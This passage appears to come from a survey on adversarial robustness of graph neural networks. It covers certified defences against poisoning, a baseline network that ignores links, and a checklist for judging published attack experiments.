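For poisoning, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the links among k groups and trains one classifier on each. Each link change affects only one group, so it can alter at most one vote. If 34 of 50 classifiers choose the winning class and 10 choose the runner-up, the result survives any 11 changes, and a twelfth can at most produce a tie. The same count would apply to changes after training if each classifier still received only its own group's links.

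Sparse graphs limit this approach. With more than 50 groups, the graphs for CoraML have almost no links left, and the classifiers perform like a network that ignores links, which is already immune to every link change. Gosch and colleagues therefore restore some of the lost structure by adding artificial links predicted from the data in each classifier's group.

A network that ignores links is a useful baseline for any attack or defence on a graph. If an attack pushes a graph network's accuracy below this baseline, as EvA did on CoraML at a budget of about 5%, the defender would have done better to discard the links. The baseline can also show when a claim of robustness is misleading. Ngo and colleagues found that the defence GNNGuard resisted every attack on the Chameleon dataset, but only because it had deleted all the links.

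### A checklist for published experiments

1. Did every method have the same permitted changes, budget and queries, including queries for training?
2. Did random search get as many tries as the other methods, and could all its changes affect the target?
3. Did each method return the best input it had queried?
4. Did the researchers tune the baselines for this number of queries?
5. Do the results cover several data splits, a tuned victim, and targets with many links as well as few?
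6. Did the model train without seeing the test nodes, and how does its accuracy under attack compare with a network that ignores links?
7. Does the paper count wrong predictions, and not only a rise in the loss?
8. Does the attack get worse if the tester replaces every unsuccessful loss with the same number? If not, it is not learning from the scores.
9. How close does the attack come to the limit set by exhaustive search or a certificate, where either is feasible?
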